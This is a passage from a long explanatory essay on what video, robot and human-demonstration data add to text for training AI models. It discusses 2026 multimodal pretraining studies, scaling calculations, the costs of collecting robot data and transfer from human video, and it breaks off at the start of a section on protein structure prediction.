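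A more radical view is that visual data and text teach models the same concepts. Quanta Magazine describes the "Platonic representation hypothesis", a claim by researchers at MIT that the internal representations of vision models and language models are becoming more alike because both learn from shadows of the same world. If so, enough video might eventually teach a model the concepts that text does. But *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that the similarity becomes less clear when researchers compare the models on larger collections. Given a picture of a car, a vision model may pick out another car photographed from the same angle, while a language model picks out a description of the same make of car in a different pose. Both models match cars with cars, but only the language model matches them by make, which a mechanic would find more useful.

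### What the 2026 mathematics results add

The case that abstract reasoning needs little perception became much stronger in 2026. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two scores, Epoch AI corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but the corrections cannot explain a rise of that size.

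A language model with no body and no childhood can do mathematics that few people can. This is strong evidence against the view that such reasoning has to grow out of handling objects and walking along paths. A defender of Lakoff and Núñez could reply that people with bodies wrote the mathematics the model learned from. That is fair, but it implies that the model could get what it needed from their writing.

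OpenAI's main models have learned from images since GPT-4, so Astra's performance is not clear evidence of what a model can learn from text alone. The company has not shown how Astra would perform without image training. Diagrams might help with geometry, or the images might make no difference.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models on large numbers of problems. A model trained this way can find methods that no writer showed it, so its skill need not be the copy of human thought that Levine's account would suggest. Text may have given it a starting point from which trial and error could succeed.

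Where a computer can check a model's work, the model can also get past the imitation ceiling without cameras or instruments. A computer can check a mathematical answer, and with a formal language such as Lean it can check every step of a proof. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with Lean proofs. A proof checker cannot determine whether a drug works or how a cup will fall, so those questions still require measurements. Astra's success shows that perceptual data may be unnecessary for abstract reasoning, but it doesn't show whether such data would help, because no one has given a video model comparable training on mathematics.

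### Rejecting the choice between text and video

Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks the division into modalities is a mistake. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he argues against building general intelligence by joining separate models of text, images and actions. One picture can have many correct captions, and one instruction can have many correct movements, so aligning each pair oversimplifies how the two are related. He would instead use one perception system for text, images and video, and one action system for both writing and movement. He says current models miscount the letters in a word, for example, partly because they can't see what they are writing.

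Spiegel agrees with Levine that today's models copy finished human concepts without learning how people formed them. He also separates problems that exist in symbols from problems that do not. Two people can play Othello with pen and paper, but nobody can sweep a floor that way. Mathematics, like Othello, exists in symbols, so the 2026 results fit this distinction well. They fit less well with his claim that models become increasingly limited as tasks grow more complex and move away from their training data. Spiegel accepts that his alternative would be less efficient, and he doubts it would be profitable while narrower models keep selling.

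Manning wants to keep language at the centre but connect it to vision. In today's combined models, he says, language does 90% of the work "and the vision barely works". He thinks people, too, process most of what they see only as a rough summary, such as "there's another guy over there". He sees language, mathematics and programming languages as tools people invented to think through long chains of cause and effect. This is his main disagreement with LeCun, whose JEPA models don't use symbols.

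Language can make a thought possible without being the thought itself, so the brain studies do not necessarily contradict Manning. Michael Frank and colleagues, including Fedorenko, showed this in 2008 with speakers of Pirahã, an Amazonian language that they found has no words for exact numbers. The speakers could match a row of objects one for one while they could see it, but without a word for the quantity they could not reliably remember it.

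## Experiments that train one model on text and video together

The most direct way to measure what video adds to text is to train two models on the same text, give one of them video as well, and compare them. Researchers at Meta published two sets of experiments like this in 2026, one with New York University and one with the University of Oxford. In both, training on text made the models better at working with pictures, but adding pictures and video did little to improve their abilities with text.

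### Why the models must start from scratch

Developers build most systems that accept images by training a language model on text, attaching an image encoder, and then training it further on a much smaller collection of pictures. If such a system predicts that a stack of plates will topple, it may have learned this from the pictures or from stories in which plates topple. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) removed this ambiguity by training their models on text and visual data together from the beginning. LeCun, one of the paper's senior researchers, took part before he left Meta, according to The Decoder.

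*Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026), the study by Meta and Oxford, gives a further reason to introduce pictures early. The researchers trained models on up to 800 billion tokens of text, then gave each one the same additional training on text and pictures. The longer a model had trained on text alone, the less it used a picture when describing it, an effect the researchers call "vision laziness". A model that can guess most of a caption from its first few words gains little from using the picture. So if adding video to a finished language model hardly changes its abilities, the late start could be the reason.

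### Adding video to the same text

The standard model of Tong and colleagues uses 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, to process each token. It learns to predict the next token of text and to remove noise from video frames, as video generators do. Training reduces a weighted sum of the two errors:

loss = error on text + 3 × error on frames

One model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text, and another trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video without captions. The team took one frame per second and turned each frame into 256 tokens, so the video came to about 560,000 hours, or 0.02% of what YouTube held in 2024.

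To compare the models, they measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text it has not seen:

perplexity = exp(average of −ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 13 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

On held-out web pages, the model trained with video did slightly better than the one trained on text alone. On Notes, an internal Meta collection that is less like the training text, it did slightly worse. Differences were also small in the study's runs that added pictures instead of video. A model trained with pictures reached a perplexity (lower is better) of 13.3 on web pages, compared with 13.6 for text alone. When the researchers switched to a mixture of experts, a design with many more parameters that uses only some of them for each token, the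 model trained with pictures did worse, scoring 12.3 compared with 12.0 for text alone.

The model that received video trained on twice as many tokens, which gives video an advantage in the comparison. That is the right test for a developer who has run out of text, but one with unused text would probably gain more from training on that.

Captioned pictures harmed text prediction more than video did. Tong and colleagues attribute this to the captions, whose language differs from that of ordinary web pages. Of the several sets of captions they compared, those least like web text did the most damage, especially on Notes, so the captions seem to have interfered more than the pictures did. But developers can't simply leave captioned pictures out, because the models needed them to learn to generate images on request and to answer questions about images.

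Video helped most when the task was visual. In one test, the model received four frames from a moving robot's camera and a movement written in numbers, and had to predict the next view. It could then plan a route by predicting the results of 120 possible sequences of movements and choosing those that ended closest to a picture of the goal. A model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot recordings and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of robot recordings. Adding text or captioned pictures also helped, but less than video. With the total fixed at 200 billion tokens, the model needed only about 1% of the data to be robot recordings to come close to its best performance. Ordinary video had apparently taught it most of what it needed to know about how a view changes as the camera moves.

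Video also helped models answer questions about pictures. Models trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of other data did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. This is weaker evidence for video, because plain text and captioned pictures produced the same kind of improvement. The result may mostly show that varied data is better than a large amount of one kind.

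### How much more visual data a larger model needs

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can spend it on a larger model or on more training data. If the model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, the number of operations, C, is roughly:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

At each of several budgets, Tong and colleagues trained models of different sizes and found the one with the lowest error. The best size and the best amount of data both rise as powers of the budget:

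N ∝ Cᵃ and D ∝ Cᵇ, with a + b = 1

Combining the two relations gives D ∝ N^(b/a), where D is the amount of data that suits a model of size N and ∝ means "is proportional to". In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, the exponents for text and images are quite different.

| | a (model size) | b (data) | b/a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, dense model | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.13 |
| Images, dense model | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1.70 |
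| Text, mixture of experts | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.44 |
| Images, mixture of experts | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.78 |

Dividing the need for visual data by the need for text in a dense model gives:

N^1.70 ÷ N^1.13 = N^0.57

When a model grows from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, the need for visual data relative to text grows by a factor of 100^0.57, or about 14. Growing from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters raises it by a factor of 1,000^0.57, or about 51.

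If a model with 1 billion parameters learned best from 20 billion tokens each of text and images, a model with 1 trillion parameters would need about 48 trillion tokens of text and roughly 2,500 trillion of images. Everything on YouTube in 2024, at 256 tokens per second of video, would supply only about 2,200 trillion.

A mixture of experts reduces the imbalance. With its exponents, the same calculation gives a factor of about 5 at 100 billion active parameters and 10 at 1 trillion.

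The factor of 51 is very sensitive to small errors. It would be about 20 if the data exponent for images were 0.61 instead of 0.63. It is also a long extrapolation, since training the trillion-parameter model in the example would take about 15 million times the 10²¹ operations at which Tong and colleagues compared their models. They measured the error for vision on still pictures with captions, so the exponents for video could be different. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because in both designs the best image models used more data per parameter as the compute budget grew.

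### Text helps vision more than vision helps text

To see how text and pictures affect each other, Tong and colleagues trained models on combinations of up to 100 billion tokens of each. Adding text to any given amount of picture data improved the generated images, but adding pictures to a given amount of text hardly changed the model's perplexity. They point out that people request images in words, so a model that understands words better will score higher on some image-generation tests.

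The Meta and Oxford researchers checked this by also training models to generate pictures without a written request. Adding text still reduced the error, so better understanding of the request cannot be the whole explanation. They also separated image understanding, in which a model produces text about a picture, from image generation, in which it produces the picture. They held the data for one ability fixed at 50 billion tokens and added up to 200 billion tokens of data for another.

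| Data added | Effect on language | Effect on image understanding | Effect on image generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | | Better on every group of tests | Better |
| Image understanding | Slightly worse | | Better |
| Image generation | Little change | Little change | |

Like Tong and colleagues, they attribute the slight decline in language performance to the unusual wording of captions. The pattern also held when they replaced the image encoder with raw pixels or either of two other image representations.

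At least some of the benefit of text must come from how training on it changes the network, and not from knowledge about the world that also applies to pictures. In the same study, the researchers paired photographs with three kinds of text: ordinary web pages, nonsense words, and single letters repeated a few times. The repeated letters contain no knowledge of the world, yet they reduced the error in generating pictures more than the web pages did.

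### Removing a concept from one task

These comparisons show that image generation adds little to understanding, but they don't show whether the model learned nothing useful from it or learned something it could not apply. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* includes a test to distinguish the two. The researchers used computer-drawn scenes of up to seven coloured shapes. The model learned to generate each scene from a caption and, as a second task, to describe it and answer questions about it. The researchers removed a concept, such as yellow, from only one of the two tasks. For comparison, they trained other models with the concept in both tasks or in neither.

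Colours and shapes did not carry over between understanding and drawing. A model that had learned to answer questions about yellow objects was no better at drawing them than a model that had never encountered yellow, and learning to draw them did not help a model answer questions about them. Sizes, numbers of objects and positions carried over somewhat from understanding to drawing. Only counting carried over from drawing to understanding, and only slightly.

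The researchers then gave the models some training on the missing colour or shape. Models that had already learned to draw it learned to recognise it much faster than models that had never encountered it, with average accuracy 13 to 27 percentage points higher during this training. So drawing yellow objects had taught the model something about yellow, even though the earlier test found no sign of it. A model that had only answered questions about a colour had no such head start in learning to draw it.

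This result matters for all attempts to measure what visual data contributes, because a model may have learned something from video that does not appear in its answers until further training connects it to words. It also shows that using the same parts of a network for two tasks does not guarantee a shared concept. Tong and colleagues had found that their mixture-of-experts model used almost the same experts to generate pictures as to describe them, and took this as a sign that it represented pictures in a unified way. The models in the concept test, however, could not apply "yellow" from one task to the other.

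### Why the two video results differ

The Meta and Oxford researchers also tested how different kinds of visual data affect text prediction. They trained each model on 50 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion visual tokens, then compared its perplexity (lower is better) with that of a model trained on the text alone.

| Visual data | Change in perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain coloured backgrounds | −0.211 |
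| Random noise | −0.183 |
| Video | +0.052 |
| Photographs | +0.075 |

Training on blank coloured rectangles improved the model's predictions of text, while training on video made them slightly worse. The researchers suggest that simple pictures strengthen parts of the network that text also uses, whereas complex pictures compete with text for the network's limited capacity. The rectangles helped only when text and pictures had some separate parameters. When text and pictures shared all parameters, the rectangles raised perplexity by 0.272. This is good evidence of competition, but it doesn't explain why predicting a blank rectangle should help with text.

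Tong and colleagues had found that video slightly improved predictions of web text, using a very similar model. Their experiment differed in at least two ways that could matter:

- **Amount of text.** They used 520 billion tokens of text, more than ten times as much.
- **Kind of video.** They used raw footage without words, at one frame a second. The later study used eight frames from each clip in a collection of instructional videos with accompanying text.

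The kind of video is a more likely explanation than competition for capacity. If capacity were the main cause, performance should have dropped more in the longer run, because the same number of parameters had to fit ten times as much data. If the later model also trained on the text that came with the clips, that text may have interfered as captions did. Neither study changed these conditions one at a time, so this is only a guess.

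The difference could also be partly due to chance. The later study used the same random seed for every run, so we can't tell how much perplexity would vary if the researchers repeated the training with different seeds. The change of 0.052 is only about 0.3% of the perplexities in its larger runs, which were between about 15 and 19. Together, the two studies suggest that video at this scale has almost no effect on how well a model predicts text.

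The models may still have learned something from the video, since perplexity is a poor measure of the knowledge that video might add. Learning how dough feels, for example, would hardly improve a model's predictions of recipe text, because recipes leave that out. Perplexity is a fairer test of whether video teaches general reasoning, since reasoning helps predict text, and here the models show no clear benefit.

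### Where visual reasoning comes from

Text might contribute a lot to reasoning about pictures, even if video contributes little to reasoning about text. Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Learning to See Before Seeing*. They trained models on different mixtures of text, then attached an image encoder to each, gave them all the same visual training, and tested them on questions about pictures.

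Most of their models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens. As the share of text about code, mathematics and scientific reasoning rose to 75%, the models got steadily better at answering questions about pictures, especially questions that require reasoning. The improvement on reasoning questions appeared with three different image encoders. The models also needed text that describes how things look, but only a small amount. The best mixture in one search had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description.

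When Han and colleagues removed examples that exercise perception from the later visual training, the models' performance fell most on reading text in images and on general recognition. Removing reasoning examples did much less harm. They concluded that models acquire visual reasoning mainly from text, and perception mainly from the encoder and visual training. Their conclusion about reasoning fits Levine's view that text gives a model access to reasoning that people have already done.

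Their largest experiment supports this conclusion less well. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each, one with 33% reasoning text and the other with 52%. The second model scored higher overall on visual questions (38.6 compared with 37.3), but most of the gain came from the groups of questions that depend on perception, where it scored 2.7 and 2.1 points higher. It gained only 0.7 and 0.3 points on the groups that depend more on reasoning. If reasoning text mainly improved visual reasoning, the gains should have been larger on the reasoning groups, although the two mixtures also differed in other respects.

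The models' explanations of their answers give a similar reason for caution. Increasing the share of text about code from zero to 100% made the explanations more than six times longer, but another language model judged only 9.5% of them logically sound, up from 4.5%. The models had therefore learned to write at length more than to reason. Models can also answer some questions about pictures without seeing the picture, which makes text look more useful for vision than it is.

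Experiments on existing models give some support for transfer from text to images. Son, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought*, gave several models further training in reasoning on Korean text alone and found gains on tests with images too. The new text may have helped the models use visual abilities they already had from earlier training.

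### Larger models and harder tests

Visual training may do more for text in larger models. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, has reported that reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised the text scores of its model Kimi K2.5. This is the opposite of the usual pattern, but the model had already learned a great deal from text. Solving visual problems also gives a model practice in reasoning in words, so the gain could come from that practice rather than from the pictures.

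In a larger experiment, the Meta and Oxford researchers also found evidence that introducing pictures early slightly helps language. They trained mixture-of-experts models with 13.5 billion parameters, 1.5 billion of them active for each token, on 2 trillion tokens. A model that received pictures from the start scored 52.9% on language tests, and one that received the same amount of picture data only after 60% of its training scored 51.8%. Both models received pictures, so the comparison doesn't show that either did better than it would have on text alone.

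Those language tests covered common sense, reading and general knowledge. Tong and colleagues measured language only by perplexity. Neither study tested written mathematics, where language models have made some of their most striking progress, and the models were probably too small to do much of it. The Meta and Oxford researchers suggest that a much larger model might use picture generation as an internal simulator for physical reasoning, but nobody has shown this in a model trained from scratch.

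Human writing also influenced what the models received from visual data, even from video without words. Both studies normally passed pictures through SigLIP 2, an encoder that had learned from captioned images which features to represent. This influence probably doesn't explain why vision helped so little with text, because Tong and colleagues found that perplexity was about the same with every encoder they tried, and slightly better with raw pixels.

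The low frame rate is a more serious limitation. Tong and colleagues supplied only one frame a second, which is too few to show how a cup falls, and the encoder processed each frame separately.

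## Robot data: what it costs and what it teaches

Almost no interaction data existed until researchers and companies began paying people to record their own actions or a robot's, so the data's price matters as much as its content.

### What a record of actions adds to video

A video of someone opening a jar shows the hand turning but not how hard it grips. When a robot opens the jar, its computer logs the position of every joint alongside the camera images and the commands to the motors, so a model can learn which command produced which movement.

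Touch is harder to capture. Unidata, a company that sells training data for robots, says cameras miss details such as the force across a gripper, the texture of a surface and the uneven weight of a tool. Teleoperation, in which a person steers a robot remotely, only partly solves this problem. Construction Physics' *How to Train Your Robot* notes that the operator often can't feel the object, so the recordings show how a person moves without touch.

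Watching another person's choices is also a weaker guide to causes than making one's own. Suppose an operator slows the robot down whenever the floor is wet. In the recordings, the robot slips more often when it moves slowly, and a model could conclude that slowness causes slipping. In the notation of causal inference:

P(slip | slow) > P(slip | fast), but P(slip | do(slow)) < P(slip | do(fast))

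The "do" means someone sets the speed deliberately, whatever the state of the floor. A robot can estimate those probabilities by choosing its speed at random on both wet and dry floors.

### How a vision-language-action model works

Developers often use robot data to train a vision-language-action model, which is a language model adapted to see and to move. Sergey Levine, the Physical Intelligence co-founder who doubts that video alone teaches much, explained his company's model π0 to Patel:

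1. A vision encoder turns the camera images into representations.
2. The language model takes these in along with an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen". It may first write out steps for itself, such as picking up the dish and then the sponge.
3. Another part of the network, the action expert, turns the result into movements.

The language model in π0 is Gemma, which Google released openly. Gemma's training already gave it a rough concept of a sponge, so π0 doesn't have to learn that from the robot recordings.

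A language model picks each token from a fixed vocabulary, but a gripper has to stop at an exact position. The action expert therefore works much as diffusion does on video frames, starting from random numbers and refining them into a movement. A model tested by Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EgoStudy*, predicts 32 steps of movement at a time. Each step consists of 108 numbers:

2 hands × (1 wrist + 5 fingertips) × (3 numbers for position + 6 for rotation) = 108

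During training, the program compares the predicted movements with the recorded ones and adjusts the model to reduce the difference, a method called behavioural cloning. Yuan and colleagues also tested a world-action model, an alternative design that starts from a video generator and predicts both the upcoming video frames and the actions.

### The 100,000-year gap

The best-known estimate of how much robot data is missing comes from Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*, an editorial for the journal *Science Robotics*. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley, like Levine, and a co-founder of the company Ambi Robotics. He reckons that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view everything in the training data of a large vision-language model:

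100,000 years × 8,760 hours = 876 million hours

The largest teleoperated dataset he knew of held about one year of recordings, and many people and robots had taken just under a year to make it. At that pace, robots would take 100,000 years to collect as much data as the vision-language model had.

Companies have since reported much faster collection. In November 2025, the start-up Generalist announced in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that it was adding 10,000 hours of data a week. Micro1 receives 160,000 hours a month from about 4,000 people who film their household chores, according to *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future* (Yang, 2026). *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) reports that the Chinese retailer JD plans to gather 10 million hours in two years.

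| Collector | Hours a year | Years to reach 876 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Goldberg's largest dataset, 2025 | 8,760 | 100,000 |
| Generalist, November 2025 | 520,000 | 1,700 |
| Micro1, April 2026 | 1.9 million | 460 |
| JD, planned | 5 million | 175 |

These figures are based on a constant pace of collection. Generalist had over 500,000 hours of data by April 2026, and if that total doubled every year, it would reach 876 million hours in about 11 years.

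However, the groups collecting data quickly are recording people rather than robots. The gap Goldberg describes is in video combined with a robot's motion commands, and that gap has narrowed much less.

Goldberg's calculation also treats an hour of robot movement as equal to an hour of reading, although how fast people read has nothing to do with how much a model learns. Levine judged that Physical Intelligence's data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the collections used for training on text and images. Goldberg cites Kevin Black, who, like Levine, works at Physical Intelligence, for the figure of 100,000 years, so two people at one company have described the gap in ways that differ by a factor of at least a thousand.

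Nobody knows whether robots need as much data as language models do, as Levine acknowledges. A Micro1 vice president told Yang that robots need "probably billions of hours", which is more than Goldberg's figure, but Micro1 sells this data and so has an interest in a high estimate.

### Sizes and prices

The next table compares the main collections. The figures for DROID, Open X-Embodiment, AgiBot World and π0 come from *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026). ABC-130K is the largest open collection of robots performing tasks, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

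| Collection | Hours | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | 350 | Teleoperated robots in 564 scenes |
| Open X-Embodiment | 2,000 to 3,000 | 60 pooled datasets from 22 kinds of robot |
| AgiBot World | 2,976 | A fleet of 100 teleoperated robots |
| ABC-130K | 3,500 | Robots performing tasks |
| π0 (company data) | over 10,000 | Robots of seven types |
| Ambi Robotics (company figure) | about 193,000 | Working parcel-sorting robots |
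| GEN-0 (company figure) | 270,000 | People and possibly robots handling objects |
| GEN-1 (company figure) | over 500,000 | People wearing recording devices |
| Egocentric-1M (company data) | 1 million | First-person video from factories |

Outsiders can't check most of the company figures, and Generalist's descriptions of its data are not entirely consistent. In November 2025, it credited the data to a network of "data collection devices and robots". In April 2026, it said in *GEN-1* that the basic training of both models had used no robot data.

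Collecting robot data by teleoperation is slow. DROID's 50 collectors recorded an average of seven hours each in a year. To train its model RT-1, Google ran 13 robots for 17 months and collected 130,000 recordings, or about 20 per robot per day.

Tech Times' *The Data Drought* (2026) gives the best available price, citing a report by the Silicon Valley Robotics Center, a company that sells robot hardware and data-collection services. An hour of teleoperation cost about $340 in early 2024 and $118 in March 2026, all costs included. At the March 2026 price, Goldberg's 876 million hours would cost about $103 billion, 17 times the roughly $6 billion that investors put into humanoid robots in 2025.

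The figure of $118 an hour may be too low. The same article says that a company trying out a robot needs 300 to 1,200 demonstrations and a data budget of $50,000 to $150,000. That works out to $125 to $167 per demonstration, and Goldberg says a demonstration usually lasts a few minutes. Either these budgets cover much more than recording, or an hour of usable demonstrations costs far more than $118. Construction Physics says that only a fraction of teleoperation data is useful.

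Filming people can cost close to the reported price of teleoperation once the footage is processed. The filming itself can be cheap. 易 describes a garment worker in China who earned an extra 10 yuan an hour, less than two dollars, for wearing a head camera while she sewed. Someone then has to cut up the footage, describe it and work out where the hands were. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* (2026) quotes an unnamed expert who puts this processing at 500 to 700 yuan an hour, plus 100 yuan for filming. At about 7 yuan to the dollar, the total is $85 to $115 an hour.

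The expert probably had more elaborate labelling in mind, because Ma and colleagues expect the processing to be a one-off computing cost, and 易 gives selling prices of only 100 to 300 yuan an hour. Unusable footage also raises the cost. The founder of another data company told Yang that he can use only about half of what he receives.

A compromise is to have people do tasks with grippers like a robot's. For *Universal Manipulation Interface*, researchers at Stanford, Columbia and the Toyota Research Institute gave people hand-held grippers that record movements a robot can copy directly. Generalist uses wearable pincers it calls "data hands", according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

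### How much robots learn from human video

Ma and colleagues compared human and robot data by training one model on 5,000 hours of first-person human video and another on 5,000 hours of teleoperated robot recordings. Software estimated hand positions in the human video and converted them into gripper movements. The researchers then trained both models on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks and measured the error in their predicted actions on those tasks and on 25 new ones.

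| First stage of training | Error on familiar tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of human video | 0.0080 | 0.0234 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |
| 5,000 hours of robot recordings | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |

Human video did slightly better than robot data on familiar tasks and about 20% better on new ones, where adding robot data hardly helped. Ma and colleagues point to variety, since people filmed themselves in many homes and workshops while the robots mostly worked in a few laboratories. People also work faster, so the same number of hours gave more practice, with about 45,000 human actions per hundred hours compared with 8,000 robot ones.

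The benefit of more human video followed a simple curve:

error = a − b × ln(hours)

On a curve like this, each equal reduction in error requires multiplying the data by the same factor. Fifty times more video cut the error on new tasks by 13%, and another cut of that size would take 250,000 hours of video.

Ma and colleagues also tested the model on a real robot, where it succeeded 92.5% of the time with familiar objects and 90% with new ones. The alternative, a video generator, succeeded 40% and 0% of the time, but it had skipped the first stage of training. The researchers did not include the model trained on robot recordings in this test, so the claim that human video beats robot data is based only on prediction errors.

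Yuan and colleagues found smaller gains. They kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of about 1,850 hours. On recordings from a real two-handed robot, the error in predicted wrist position fell by about a fifth, but predictions of wrist rotation and finger movement did not consistently improve. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because human and robot hands differ too much and software tracks fingers too inaccurately.

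In simulated kitchens, the success rate of the vision-language-action model rose from 38.3% to 43.8%, and that of the world-action model rose from 39.6% to 45.4%. Each rate comes from 240 trials and has a standard error of about three points, so the gain for either model alone is uncertain. The similar improvement in both models is some evidence that the gains are real.

*EgoScale* (2026) reports that human video does improve skilled finger movements. It used over 20,000 hours, more than ten times as much, which could explain the difference. EconoTimes points out that it also used matched demonstrations by people and robots, so the improvement did not come from the video alone. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) describes an even larger project, Dyna-2, in which a million hours of human video continued to improve predictions on unfamiliar robot data.

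Companies report the most dramatic results. Generalist gave GEN-1 about one hour of robot data for each task and reports an average success rate of 99% on tasks such as folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model without the human recordings averaged 19%. Generalist chose the tasks, and it says GEN-1 does not reach 99% on every task the company has tried. NVIDIA used over 400,000 hours of human video for its model GR00T 2 and reports that average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%.

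Larger collections may also need larger models. In Generalist's tests of GEN-0, a model with 1 billion parameters soon stopped improving as the data grew, while models with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

A robot can learn a single task from very little video. UMIACS, a computing institute at the University of Maryland, describes a system called HumanEgo that reached 92.5% on four tasks after 30 minutes of human demonstrations per task. It outperformed teleoperation data collected over the same time by 41%.

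### Simulated and generated practice

A simulated robot can get years of practice in a few hours. Most companies that make humanoid robots teach them to walk in simulation, according to Understanding AI. They use reinforcement learning, rewarding the robot for staying upright and moving forward.

Handling objects is much harder to simulate, because the outcome depends on friction and on slight bending at the points of contact. Goldberg says an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The Allen Institute for AI tried to overcome this by varying the simulations, generating 5,704 hours of practice in 94,200 environments. The resulting model could put an apple on a plate in the real world, but the researchers did not attempt cloth, rope or tight-fitting parts.

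Trial and error also needs some early success to reward. In a 2017 experiment that Understanding AI describes, a simulated robot could not learn to hammer a nail when it was rewarded only for finishing. It learned in 50 hours with extra rewards for steps such as touching the hammer, and in about six hours after 25 human demonstrations.

A video generator could replace the hand-built simulator, and Levine expects learned models to capture fine physical detail better than human programmers can. But he told Patel that experience a system creates for itself cannot teach it anything new about the world, and only lets it practice what it has already learned from real data. A conventional simulator also depends on outside knowledge, in the form of equations that people wrote.

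### Deployment or engineering first

Levine thinks what matters is how much data a robot needs before it can start doing useful work. From then on it would collect data while paying for itself, and better data would lead to better robots and more customers. Household work suits this because most mistakes are easy to correct, unlike those in driving, and people nearby can help. His team found that once a robot was good enough, they could improve it further just by telling it what to do next. In 2025, his median guess was that robots would be able to run a household within five years.

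Robots need data before they can do the work that would produce it. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in an Understanding AI article.

Goldberg proposes starting with conventional engineering. Engineers would use geometry and physics to build separate modules for tasks such as planning a path or controlling a motor, so that they can test and repair each one. Combined with machine learning, these modules would make robots reliable enough to sell, and the robots would then collect the data. He cites Waymo's self-driving taxis and the parcel sorters of his own company, Ambi. Over four years, Ambi's machines sorted more than 100 million parcels and together recorded 22 years of data, which helped the company develop a robot that stacks parcels.

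Goldberg and Levine differ mainly over how to get the first robots to work. Goldberg, too, thinks learning will eventually surpass engineering, and both expect working robots to supply the data. The Robot Report presents the disagreement as a heated dispute, with Elon Musk and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang among those who expect data to produce capable humanoids within a few years.

Ambi's experience supports Goldberg on that point, since its robots were useful years before anyone had a general model. It also shows a weakness in both plans. The robots handled a hundred million parcels in 22 years of operation, or about one every seven seconds, and nearly all of them involved the same few movements. If Ma and colleagues are right that more robot data from narrow settings does little for new tasks, deployment could produce plenty of data without the variety that new tasks require, unless the robots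 first worked in many different jobs.

### Copying the operator and doing better

A model trained on teleoperation data still imitates people, even if it avoids human writing. Its imitation ceiling may be lower than with text, because it copies someone working through an awkward machine with little sense of touch. Recording people working with their own hands raises that ceiling to ordinary human skill.

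A model can still find new ways to combine what it has copied, as language models do. One of Physical Intelligence's robots picked up two T-shirts by accident, started to fold one, and threw the other back in the bin when it got in the way. Levine says nobody had planned for this.

Reinforcement learning could let a robot outperform the operator who demonstrates its task. Generalist says that GEN-1 learned from its own experience to work faster than its demonstrations. It folds a box in 12.1 seconds, while the company's earlier model and π0 took about 34. These times compare GEN-1 with other robots, and Generalist doesn't say how quickly a person folds the same box. The company also credits recordings of people working at full speed, so trial and error may account for only part of the gain.

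Walking is a clearer case. After the equivalent of 1,000 years of simulated practice, a model from Skild could control a four-legged robot even when engineers sawed its legs in half, though no operator had shown it how to walk on shortened legs.

### Beyond manipulation

Levine hopes that robot data will eventually improve every other ability of AI systems. One reason is that having a task gives a robot focus when it learns from video. Another is that people use physical experience to think about abstract things, as when they say a company has momentum. He cited no experiment to support this hope. The benefit he has seen is the reverse, that adding web data to a robot's training helps it cope with new situations.

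The contribution of robot data is hard to isolate in a model that began as a language model. Generalist says it trained GEN-1 from scratch on its own recordings, which makes its models a better test of what such data teaches. The successor, GEN-1.5, can attempt a new task after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds, without further training. Bai (2026), in *Il robot impara gesti osservando per pochi secondi*, reports an average success rate of 59% on ten tasks, rising to 83% after brief training on five minutes of data per task.

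Like language models, which can pick up a task from an example in the prompt, GEN-1.5 can learn from a demonstration, and Generalist says it did nothing to encourage this ability. If that is right, a model can learn how to learn from examples by training mostly on physical activity. So far, GEN-1.5 has only done this with actions lasting a few seconds, such as opening a zip or a lid. Assodigitale's *Generalist AI presenta GEN-1.5, il modello robotico che impara da una dimostrazione* (2026) notes that the company calls the performance modest.

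## Protein structure prediction

Robotics companies are still building up their data, but biologists had been measuring proteins' shapes for half a century when Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the results. In a blind test in 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted most proteins' shapes nearly as accurately as laboratories could measure them, which no scientist or earlier program had done.

### A shape that is slow to measure

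A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Myoglobin folds into a shape with a pocket for a molecule containing iron, and the iron can pick up oxygen and release it later.

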